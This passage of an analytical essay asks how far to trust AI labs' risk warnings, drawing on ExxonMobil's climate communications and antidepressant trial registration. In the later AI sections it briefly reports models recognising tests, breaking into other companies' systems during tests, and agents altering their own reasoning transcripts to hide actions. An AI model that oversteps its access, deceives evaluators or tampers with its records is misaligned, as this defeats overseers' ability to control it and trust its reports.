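Later studies of AI warnings haven't varied the speaker's interest in this way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about a book that predicts human extinction. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and nobody raised them. This is weak evidence about the general public because the audience had chosen to come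 and there was no comparison group, but it suggests that newcomers, who are least able to check a warning, are most easily moved by it.

### Coxon and Hubinger

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He said their safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake, and that private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

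Coxon left Anthropic after four months. Employees have to stay for six before they own any equity, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He still had equity in OpenAI.

It is hard to say whether Coxon's OpenAI equity gives him a reason to alarm people or to reassure them. He would gain if his warning convinced investors that AI was about to become enormously powerful, and would probably lose if governments imposed the pause he was calling for. The equity he gave up is easier to interpret, because few people give up that much money, perhaps millions of dollars, for something they do not believe.

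But his leaving the company is better evidence that he is sincere than that he is right. In the terms of the 1978 experiment, it reduced his reporting bias but not his knowledge bias. He had spent three years among people who thought AI might kill everyone, and many of them had probably chosen this work because they already thought so.

He told Mills that models now know when researchers are testing them and think about it, and that this was "just a daily fact" of the work. Outside researchers with enough access could check that. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. This made his resignation look less dramatic, so he had little reason to say it unless it was true.

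The day after Coxon's post, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment science), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

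Hubinger still worked for Anthropic, so his post deserves a closer look than one from someone who had left. A cynic could explain the 10% as a boast about how powerful the technology is, and an employee would be expected to say that his company was trying its best. It is much harder to see what Anthropic gains when the person in charge of the problem says that it has no solution. That is probably the most credible part of the post. It also concerns his own team's work, which he knows far better than the future.

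### Are the warnings marketing?

That month, ahead of the expected stock-market listings, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were issuing their own warnings and calling for independent tests of the most advanced models before release. Burke reports that they used Coxon's post to point to their own safety work. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for years, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

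It was unusual for the two companies to agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If each would warn 60% of the time even when there was no danger, for its own separate reasons, two warnings would raise the chance of danger from 20% to 36%. If the same stock market prompted both warnings, the second would add almost nothing, and the chance would stay near the 27% that one warning gives.

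Critics have suggested several things the companies might gain from raising alarm. The simplest is sales, since customers may assume that software powerful enough to end civilisation can also do routine office work. If so, the companies should prefer warnings that make their products look powerful and avoid those that make them look unreliable. Yet in the months before the listings, both companies disclosed that their models had acted beyond their instructions, which few customers want. Antivirus companies had a simpler incentive, because they sold protection against viruses that other people had made.

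More plausibly, a company warns about AI in general to present itself as the careful one. That fits the timing and Burke's description of how the companies responded to Coxon.

Alarm can also hurt the companies, because it may lead the public to demand rules. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September Quinnipiac University Poll, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Another September poll, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), found that about two thirds saw at least a moderate risk. In October, 64% said that AI was developing too fast and eight in ten wanted it kept under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). These polls don't show that the companies'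 warnings caused the concern, but they suggest that frightening the public would be a risky way to sell AI, unless the companies expected to like the rules that followed.

### Present harms

Other critics think the warnings are meant to distract attention from other problems. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which cast doubt on the evidence of harm, and with the nuclear industry, which always played down the risk of catastrophe. He argues that AI executives talk about hypothetical disasters so that politicians will forget about existing problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. He points out that some of these executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and that none of them observed it.

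Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar complaint to Burke. She said talk of existential risk was again pushing aside present dangers, such as AI systems that armies already use to kill people. Shoker worked inside one of these companies and has since left, so she deserves the same sort of hearing as Coxon.

Warnings about extinction do not seem to distract people from AI's present harms. In experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, summarised in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), people who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. The Quinnipiac poll also found that, even after a month of warnings, Americans were much more worried about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humans. *Examining Popular Arguments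 Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviewed the evidence on public debate and policy and found the claim of distraction largely unsupported.

This is good evidence about ordinary readers but weaker evidence about governments. A minister has limited staff and parliamentary time, and may have to choose between risks in a way that a survey respondent does not. Kayser-Bril notes that the president of the European Commission repeated the companies' language about extinction in September 2023, then pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act a few months later. The timing suggests a link, but companies also lobbied for weaker rules in the usual way, by complaining about the cost.

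The broken moratorium is ambiguous too. The signatories may never have meant to keep it, or each may have been afraid to stop while the others carried on. Coxon gives the second explanation for why worried researchers keep working.

### Shaping the rules

The hardest suspicion to dismiss is that the companies want to write their own rules. Burke's sources thought the companies were trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own safety protocols. A large company can gain from expensive safety requirements if its smaller competitors cannot afford them.

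A company might ask for regulation because it fears its own products or because it wants to protect itself, so the request is weaker evidence of its motives than the details of what it proposes. A company trying to protect itself would favour rules it already meets, auditors it can choose, and tests that burden newcomers most. One that was really afraid would accept rules that could delay its next model, and would let someone else decide whether the model had passed. OpenAI's pause in training would count in its favour if outsiders could verify how long the pause lasted and what the company gave up.

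The politics of September 2026 made the strategy a gamble in any case. President Trump was calling the risks to humanity a "HOAX", and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs his council of science advisers, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". But the people who dismiss the warnings also have interests at stake. Venture capitalists profit when AI companies grow quickly. Presidents like to take credit for economic growth, and AI has been driving much of the growth in the American economy.

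### What the defenders can show

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that all these explanations are clearly false, partly because experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. The third, Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company, is not worried.

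The survey shows that the worry is common even among people with nothing to sell. This is strong evidence against the crudest version of the critics' case, that the worry is only marketing. But the result depends on the question. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, also from 2024, only about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. Both findings can be true, because someone can see a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about disinformation. Quoting either one alone would be misleading.

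Alexander's individual examples are less independent than the survey. Hinton worked for Google until 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked about $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, now runs a nonprofit that warns about AI. Risking the money is evidence that he was sincere, but the nonprofit would have little reason to exist if the danger turned out to be small.

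Alexander's other main argument is that the leaders were worried before they had companies. A transcript shows Dario Amodei discussing the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2017 podcast, as an OpenAI employee, he said that he mainly worked on safety and hoped that AI developers would cooperate.

These dates rule out the idea that Amodei invented his fears to sell shares. Even if he is sincere, commercial interest could still influence when he repeats them, how loudly, and which dangers he picks. Holding a belief for a long time also doesn't make it correct. People who thought in 2013 that AI would become overwhelmingly powerful were more likely than others to start AI companies and to get funding from investors, so the heads of these companies would tend to believe it whether or not it was true.

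The old statements are also not evidence for the new and more specific ones. In 2013 Amodei was discussing what a superintelligence might do one day. His September 2026 forecast about a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet has to be based on what Anthropic has recently seen its models do, and the public can judge the forecast only if the company shows what it saw.

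## Comparing public statements with what the company knew internally

Comparing a company's public statements with its private files is the most direct way to find out whether it is telling the public what it knows. Outsiders rarely get such files, but they have some of Exxon's. In 2015 reporters published memos showing that Exxon's scientists had been warning its managers about global warming since the late 1970s. The company, which became ExxonMobil when it merged with Mobil in 1999, accused the reporters of cherry-picking. It posted some of the memos online with a list of more than 50 scientific articles by its staff, and told the public to "read all of these documents and make up your own mind".

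Two Harvard researchers did so. Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared 187 of the company's documents, which they sorted into four types:

- 32 internal documents, such as memos and briefings for managers
- 72 peer-reviewed publications, which other scientists had checked before they came out
- 47 publications without peer review, such as conference papers, speeches and pamphlets
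- 36 advertorials (paid advertisements written like editorials) from the opinion page of *The New York Times*

### How they coded the documents

Supran and Oreskes looked for passages about whether global warming was real and human-caused. They coded a passage as "acknowledge" if its writer said that people were the main cause, cited a scientific consensus that they were, or took this for granted, as an engineer might when proposing a way to keep carbon dioxide out of the air. They coded it as "doubt" if the writer said it was uncertain whether the Earth was warming or whether people were contributing. They then gave each document an overall label, which could also be "acknowledge and doubt" or "no position".

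Because doubt was more reasonable in 1982 than in 1997, the researchers excused any doubt that the Earth was warming in documents published up to 1990, and any doubt that people were the cause in documents published up to 1995. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, first reached those two conclusions in 1990 and 1995 respectively. A 1982 memo that accepted the theory but doubted that warming had begun therefore counted as "acknowledge".

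One of the two researchers coded every document, and both separately coded a random 36 to check their agreement. They gave the same overall label 89% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was 0.85. This shows that two people could apply the rules consistently, but both had designed the study, and a sceptic might want a coder who had not. In *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, Supran and Oreskes (2021) later compared the wording of 180 documents by computer and again found that the company had stressed some topics in public and avoided others. Using software is less open to the charge of wishful reading, but the software counted words and topics and did not judge what position a writer took.

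### The gap between memos and advertisements

The percentages in this table cover only the documents that took a position.

| | Documents | Took a position | Acknowledge | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 72 | 47 | 83% | 2% |
| Internal | 32 | 20 | 80% | at most 5% |
| Not peer-reviewed | 47 | 35 | 66% | 17% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% | 81% |

Of 20 internal documents, 16 (80%) acknowledged human-caused warming, compared with 3 of 26 advertorials (12%). Twenty-one of the advertorials expressed doubt about it.

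The 80% depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt, because all but two of the internal documents date from before the IPCC's first report in 1990. Without the allowance, only 3 of 18 internal documents (17%) acknowledge human-caused warming without expressing doubt, hardly more than the advertorials' 12%. Another 11 acknowledge it but also express doubt. Only 4 (22%) express doubt alone, compared with 81% of the advertorials. The safest conclusion is that Exxon's staff discussed both the evidence and the uncertainty internally, while its advertisements mainly presented the uncertainty.

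In a typical example, a 1982 Exxon briefing said that there was no unambiguous evidence yet that the Earth was warming, and that nobody was likely to detect any warming before 1995. Its best estimate was that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1°C. Fifteen years later, a Mobil advertorial said that "we still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play".

A 1982 memo can't show what managers believed when they approved a 1997 advertisement, because people can change their minds, though it is hard to see why the company would have become less sure as the science became firmer. The company's scientific papers are more useful for comparison because they appeared in the same years as the advertisements. Haroon Kheshgi, who joined Exxon in 1986, co-wrote 52 of the 72 peer-reviewed publications. He also contributed to the 1995 IPCC report that found a "discernible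 human influence on global climate". In 2004 he published a paper about storing carbon dioxide in the ocean to limit climate change. That year ExxonMobil said in an advertorial that scientific uncertainties still made it hard to determine the human role in recent warming.

Sometimes the advertisements misused other people's science. In 2000, one printed a graph of past sea temperatures to suggest that recent warming might be natural. Lloyd Keigwin, the oceanographer whose data it used, called this "very misleading" because his measurements came from the Sargasso Sea and did not represent the whole planet.

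The advertorials also never mentioned that limits on emissions could force companies to leave some of their coal, oil and gas in the ground. Twenty-four of the other documents touched on this possibility.

### Checking the company's forecasts

The 2017 study showed that Exxon's scientists mostly accepted the theory of global warming, but it did not show how accurate their own forecasts were. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes went back to the internal and peer-reviewed documents for *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023) and found 16 temperature forecasts in 12 of them, dated 1977 to 2003. Company scientists produced 12 of the forecasts with their own models, usually with help from academics, and copied the other four from outside research. Supran and colleagues converted the old graphs into numbers and compared each forecast with the temperatures that followed, in most cases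 up to 2019.

They first compared the predicted and actual warming per decade. They called a forecast consistent with reality if statistical uncertainty could explain the difference (the 95% confidence interval for the difference had to include zero). Ten of the 16 forecasts passed. Of the six that failed, two predicted too much warming and four too little.

But a good climate model can give a bad forecast if people burn more or less fuel than its makers assumed. To allow for this, Supran and colleagues also divided the warming by the change in radiative forcing, the extra heating caused by greenhouse gases and other human influences, in watts per square metre. They multiplied the result by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

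implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Twelve of the 16 passed this test. The pass rate ranges from 63% to 83%, depending on the test and whether several forecasts in one graph count separately.

A vague forecast passes such tests more easily than a precise one, because a wide range is more likely to include the truth. The team therefore also gave each forecast a skill score, which compares its error with the error of predicting no change at all. In simplified form:

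skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of predicting no change)

Suppose a model predicted warming of 0.15°C per decade and the world warmed by 0.20°C per decade. The model's error is 0.05°C, a quarter of the 0.20°C error from predicting no warming, so the model scores 75%. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and a forecast less accurate than predicting no warming scores below zero.

The 16 forecasts averaged 67%, both for warming over time and after the adjustment for forcing. Those from the company's own models averaged 72% on the first measure and 75% on the second. Eighteen academic and government forecasts from 1970 to 2007 averaged 69%. The forecasts that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66% for warming over time. Exxon's earliest forecast, from 1977, was its worst and predicted too much warming.

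Exxon's scientists couldn't have known in 1982 that their forecasts would turn out well, so the scores alone do not prove that anyone lied. Their statements at the time about uncertainty are better evidence. Their margins of error were similar to those of outside scientists, and none of the scientists suggested that human-caused warming would not happen. In ten internal reports and one paper from 1979 to 1985, they estimated when the warming would become detectable. The median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC announced in 1995 that it had detected a human influence.

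The company's chief executives publicly dismissed such models. Rex Tillerson called them "not competent" in 2013. Two years later he said nobody really knew how the climate would differ between 450 and 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide, though Exxon's 1982 forecast had implied a difference of 1.3°C.

The results also show that Exxon's scientists knew only about as much as those in universities and government. Exxon made a known danger seem more doubtful than its own scientists thought it was, but unlike Kehoe, it did not have a near-monopoly on the data.

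### ExxonMobil's objections

Vijay Swarup, ExxonMobil's vice president for research and development, made two main objections to the 2017 study in the journal that had published it (Swarup, 2020, *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*).

Swarup complained that Supran and Oreskes had looked at less than 3% of the available advertorials. Their sample came from a collection made by Greenpeace, which has long campaigned against the company, and Swarup called the selection cherry-picked, according to InsideClimate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*. (InsideClimate News published the Exxon memos in 2015, so it is a party to the dispute.) Supran and Oreskes (2020) pointed out in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* that most of the advertorials were about other subjects.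 Mobil had bought one almost every Thursday from 1972 to 2001.

They also searched a newspaper archive for more advertisements, which brought the total, including the original 36, to 1,448 from 1924 to 2013. Only 61 of these took a position on whether global warming was real and human-caused, and 39 of the 61 dated from 1989 to 2004, the years covered by the original sample. Of the 39, 72% expressed doubt and 21% acknowledged human-caused warming.

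Supran and Oreskes say this strengthens their conclusion. It rests on more evidence, but the share of advertorials expressing doubt fell from 81% to 72%. If they changed few of their original codes, only about 7 of the 13 newly found advertorials from those years expressed doubt and about 5 acknowledged warming. So Greenpeace's collection probably leaned towards the worst examples, but correcting for this still leaves a very large gap. Across all years, the share expressing doubt drops to 51%, mainly because the company changed its tone after 2004. Its later advertisements talked about reducing emissions and the "risks" of climate change, but still didn't say outright that people were causing it.

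Swarup's other objection, that the study treated two companies as one, is more serious. The internal memos came from Exxon, but almost all the advertorials from before the merger were Mobil's. If one company's scientists know something and another company denies it, neither company has contradicted itself. Supran and Oreskes reply that they had named the company behind each advertorial, and that ExxonMobil inherited responsibility for both companies. Their reply may establish who is responsible for the advertorials, but it doesn't show what Mobil knew when it ran them.

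Between 2000 and 2004, the merged company ExxonMobil placed 16 advertorials that took a position on climate change. Twelve of them (75%) expressed doubt, so the company contradicted its own scientists. Before the merger, Mobil had warned in a 1983 internal report that doubling carbon dioxide could warm the Earth by 1.7 to 3.3°C, and that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. It also co-wrote a 1995 briefing for an industry group, which described climate contrarians' arguments as unconvincing. Two years later, Mobil ran most of the nine 1997 advertorials that expressed doubt. This is good evidence that Mobil knew better, but it rests on far fewer documents than the case against Exxon.

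Both sides had money or reputations at stake. Harvard and the Rockefeller Family Fund paid for the 2017 study. (InsideClimate News names the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, which also funds InsideClimate News.) Supran and Oreskes have been paid to speak and write about their work. They have also advised lawyers in climate lawsuits without charge, and Oreskes was once a paid consultant to a law firm suing ExxonMobil. They disclosed all this, though some of it only in the 2023 paper.

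Swarup worked for the company he was defending. He also cited a critical review by Kimberly Neuendorf of Cleveland State University, which he said was done at ExxonMobil's request. He did not mention that ExxonMobil had paid for it, or that it was written for the company's defence in court. Readers can check the coding without judging either side's motives, because the 2017 study quotes the passages behind every code. According to Supran and Oreskes, Swarup did not dispute how they had coded any of the 187 documents.

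Misleading the public is not necessarily illegal, and Supran and Oreskes take no view on whether ExxonMobil broke the law. Columbia Journalism Review's *Exxon's snake oil* reports that New York State sought up to $1.6 billion from the company in a fraud case and lost.

### Why the channel matters

Exxon's scientists published credible research in journals while the company ran misleading advertisements in newspapers. Journal reviewers can reject a bad argument, and scientists who publish nonsense lose the respect of their colleagues. An advertisement needs approval only from the company that pays for it and the newspaper paid to run it.

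The advertisements reached far more people than the company's peer-reviewed publications. Half of those publications had been cited 21 times or fewer, which suggests that each had tens or hundreds of readers. The advertorials cost about $31,000 each in 2016 dollars and could reach millions. By 1983 Mobil's press office believed that its advertorials, which then dealt mostly with other issues, had moved the newspaper's editorials towards the company's positions. "Of course, we can't prove a direct relationship," it added, in an internal report quoted in The Nation's *Why Are ‘The New York Times’ and ‘The Washington Post’ Producing Ads*.

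Exxon's good science may even have made its bad advertising more persuasive. A 1978 memo said that climate research would have "great public relations value", and a 1982 letter said the research gave Exxon the credentials to speak with authority. By the late 1980s the company's communications plan was to "emphasize the uncertainty". A company's scientific record is therefore a poor reason to believe its advertisements, its lobbyists or its chief executive.

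A company's published research gives outsiders something to check its public statements against. By 2000, anyone with access to a good university library could have compared ExxonMobil's advertorials with the papers its own scientists were publishing, without any leaked memos, but few people had a reason to read both. The advertorials differed from the papers as much as they differed from the internal memos.

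### What the method cannot do

A comparison with internal documents usually comes too late to protect anyone. Exxon's managers saw their first forecast of global warming in 1977, but it didn't become public until 38 years later, long after the company's advertising campaign had ended.

The files are also incomplete. Supran and Oreskes had 32 internal documents from a company that must have produced many thousands, and outsiders don't know what the rest contain. Some of the 32 came from reporters looking for a scandal and some from the company, which was defending itself. These biases may partly cancel out, but nobody can tell by how much. Almost none of the documents date from the years when the advertisements ran, when managers' private views would matter most.

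The coding also handles silence poorly. Supran and Oreskes left documents with no position out of their percentages, so a company that never mentioned a danger in public would have no advertisements to count. They found one such silence, about fuel left in the ground, only because they searched for that topic separately. A company that has learned from ExxonMobil's troubles might well prefer to say nothing.

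### Trying the same test on AI companies

The closest AI equivalent of the Exxon study so far uses only public sources. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues coded 100 news articles for signs of regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they should oversee. Their list of 27 mechanisms includes lobbying, breaking existing laws, playing down risks and hiring former officials.

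The analysis found 249 instances. The most common argument against regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

These counts depend heavily on which articles the team chose. It drew 25 from a collection researchers had shared in a private forum, and 75 from Reuters coverage around AI summits and negotiations over the EU's AI Act between 2023 and 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. The University of Edinburgh's public summary, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, describes all 100 as stories published around these events, so universities too can be less careful in publicity than in papers.

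The coding was also harder than in the Exxon study. Two people coded each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same for 44 and none of the same for 35. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a final list. Some disagreement was inevitable because they could choose several of 27 mechanisms for each article, but the study's exact counts deserve little weight. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what effect it has.

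Even perfect coding of news reports could not show what a company privately knew. If an executive tells Reuters that a proposed rule is unnecessary, the report is evidence of what he said, but not of whether he had read a test result that morning showing why the rule was needed. Birhane and colleagues had public statements, comparable to the advertorials in the Exxon study, but no internal memos to compare them with. A reporter can sometimes supply such memos, as happened in 2015, but only if somebody leaks them.

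A proper check of a company's public statements would start with dated results from its own experiments. Suppose a lab tests an unreleased model in March and finds that it hides its mistakes in 9 tasks out of 100. In June the company publishes a system card, a document released with a model that reports its tests, abilities and known risks, and calls this behaviour rare. In July an executive tells a parliamentary committee that the company has never seen it. Whether 9 in 100 counts as rare is debatable, but the executive's statement is wrong. If the staff had retrained the model in April and then found no hidden mistakes, though, the company could truthfully say that it had not seen the problem in the version it released. An outsider would need the date and model version for each result to tell these cases apart.

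The company would also have to keep copies of the models it tested, including those it never released. Supran and colleagues could check a forecast from 1982 against thermometer readings, but nobody can repeat a test on a model that the company has deleted. To show that a statement was dishonest and not just mistaken, a judge would need to know which of the people who approved it had already received the results. The company would therefore have to keep reports, messages and drafts, under a rule that specifies in advance which records to keep and for how long. Without such a rule, it could routinely delete them before anyone asked for them.

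Outside scientists can't reach a consensus about a model they have never seen, so there would be no equivalent of the IPCC's 1990 and 1995 reports for judging when doubt stopped being reasonable. The company's public statements would have to be compared with its own test results. That comparison could reveal false reassurance, and also exaggeration if the company's warnings went well beyond what its tests had found.

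At a briefing in September 2026, Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, said that labs often run their most capable models internally with key safeguards switched off, and suggested that the evaluations they publish before release may not reflect how they actually use the models. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that their models broke into other companies' systems during tests run without some of the usual safeguards. Chan was generalizing from a few incidents, and only the labs' records could show how common the practice is.

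Those records may not be reliable either. Chan's colleague Sam Manning said that AI agents in one of the incidents had tried to hide what they did by altering the transcripts of their own reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". For its files to count as evidence, a lab would have to store them where its models could not change them and have people check at least a sample.

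## Making it visible when unfavourable results are withheld

Good records inside a lab don't help outsiders who don't know a test took place. A company can mislead people without publishing anything false if it runs several studies and releases only the ones that suit it, a practice called selective reporting. Medical researchers have measured this unusually well because drug companies must show regulators results that they can keep from everyone else.

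### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. The FDA also sees the plan for each trial before it begins, so the company can't hide a failed trial from the agency or change what the trial was supposed to measure. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner of Oregon Health & Science University and his colleagues, compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients, with what had appeared in medical journals.

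| | FDA thought the trial positive | FDA thought it negative or questionable |
|---|---|---|
| Published with the same conclusion | 37 | 3 |
| Published as if positive | 0 | 11 |
| Not published | 1 | 22 |
| Total | 38 | 36 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) looked positive. The FDA judged only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) to be positive. On average, the drugs looked 32% more effective in the journals than in the full data. They still did better than placebo in the full data, so doctors who relied on the journals were right that the drugs worked but overestimated how well.

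The 11 trials published as if positive may be harder for a reader to spot than the 22 missing ones. A trial usually measures patients in several ways and at several times, and with enough measurements one or two will probably look good by chance. The company can open its paper with one of those and mention the planned measurement later, or leave it out.

Turner's team could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Earlier research suggests that authors never submitted most unpublished studies, according to *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* (Rasmussen, Lee and Bero, 2009).

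### How registration works

Registration means listing a study publicly before it starts, so that people can notice if the result never appears. The timing matters because the company has to commit itself before it knows whether the result will be favourable.

The United States opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but at first few companies used it outside cancer research. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals would consider a trial for publication only if it was on a public register before the first patient enrolled. The rule covered trials that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005, and trials already under way had until 13 September to register. ClinicalTrials.gov held 13,153 trials before the policy and 22,714 a month after the policy took effect, according to *Clinical trial registration*.

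Refusing to publish unregistered trials can influence even a company that would hide a bad result, because when a trial begins, the company doesn't know whether it will want to hide the result or advertise it. To keep the chance of a paper in a leading journal, it has to register all its trials, including those that will fail.

A registered drug trial in the United States now goes through these steps:

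1. The company files an entry that describes the trial, and the register dates it and gives it a number.
2. The company enrols patients and runs the trial.
3. Within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, it posts a summary of the results on the register, even if no journal has published them.
4. If it writes a paper, it prints the trial's number, so that readers can compare the paper with the original entry.

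*Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) lists the 20 items the entry had that year. They include who pays for the trial, the condition and treatment, who may take part, how many patients the company plans to enrol, and the main outcome and when it will be measured, such as blood pressure at 12 months. Registering the main outcome does the most to prevent the trick behind the 11 misleading papers, because readers can see if a paper leads with a different one.

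Some companies had been writing "investigational drug" on the form where the law required the drug's name. The editors said they would treat such entries as inadequate. The list has since grown to 24 items. ICMJE's current guidance, *L. Clinical Trials*, warns that registering a trial late, for example when submitting the paper, serves none of the purposes of registration.

A 1997 US law already required companies to register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. Congress extended this requirement in 2007 to most other drug and device trials, and a federal rule that took effect in 2017 expanded it further. The table compares the law with the editors' rule, using the official summary, *FDAAA 801 and the Final Rule*, and a comparison of sanctions by COGR, an association of American research universities.

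| | Journal editors' rule | US law |
|---|---|---|
| Trials covered | All trials that assign people to a health treatment | Most trials of drugs and medical devices with a US connection, except the earliest stage |
| Deadline for registering | Before the first patient enrols | 21 days after the first patient enrols |
| Deadline for results | None | One year after the main data are in, with delays of up to two more years for unapproved products and new uses |
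| Who enforces it | Each journal's editors | Mainly the FDA |
| Penalty | Refusal to publish | Fines of up to $10,000 a day, and loss of federal research grants |

Until 2017, the law did not require companies to post results for products that the FDA had never approved. A drug that failed its trials was unlikely to win approval, so companies could legally withhold many of their worst results. Other researchers could then have given patients a similar drug without knowing that the first had failed.

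### What a clean result or a silence is worth

Suppose 300 of 1,000 new products have a hidden hazard, so the chance that a given product is hazardous is 30% before any test. A safety test detects 80% of the hazardous products and gives a false alarm for 10% of the harmless ones.

If each company registers and runs one test, 60 hazardous products and 630 harmless ones will pass. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of a hazard to 60 in 690, or about 9%.

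Without registration, a company can run the test three times and publish any clean result as if it were the only one. A hazardous product will pass at least once 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), so 146 of the 300 will get a clean result, along with 699 of the 700 harmless products. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a product is hazardous only from 30% to 17%. The published result looks the same as one from a single test, so a reader who assumes the company ran only one will think the chance of a hazard is about half what it is.

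Registration also changes what people can learn when a company publishes nothing. The table assumes that companies publish clean results and hide the others.

| What the public sees | Hazardous products | Harmless products | Chance of a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean result from one registered test | 60 | 630 | 9% |
| A clean result, the best of three unregistered tests | 146 | 699 | 17% |
| No result from a registered test | 240 | 70 | 77% |
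| No result, and an even chance that nobody ran a test | 270 | 385 | 41% |

When people know that a test took place, they can learn as much from the company's silence as from a published alarming result. When there may have been no test, silence raises the estimated chance of a hazard only from 30% to 41%, and most people would probably not notice the silence. Registering tests can therefore discourage a company from hiding a result even if nobody forces it to publish.

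These figures apply if the three tests are independent. If the test misses a hazard for the same reason each time, repeating it gives the company less of an advantage.

### Did registration change the results?

The most striking evidence that registering trials affected published results comes from heart medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, but none of the earlier ones had.

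Unpublished trials can't explain much of the drop, since researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. Kaplan and Irvin suspect that registration stopped researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved something other than the registered main outcome. If those researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, about half of the later trials might have reported a success, much as the earlier ones did.

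But many things changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care was improving, so it was harder for a new treatment to add much. The institute also became more involved in running the trials, and may have picked questions whose answers were more uncertain. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the drop. 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before the register opened in 2000, so most of them probably joined it partway through.

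The kind of outcome measured also changed, but this doesn't seem to account for the drop. More than half of the earlier trials measured stand-ins for health, such as blood pressure or artery width, which a drug can improve more easily than it can prevent deaths. But among the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's tables that measured deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, about 7 of 14 showed a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

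Rasmussen and colleagues found no evidence that registering trials reduced favourable results for cancer drugs. They examined 137 published reports on 25 drugs that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2005. Results favoured the new drug in 67% of the reports from registered trials and 53% of those from unregistered ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

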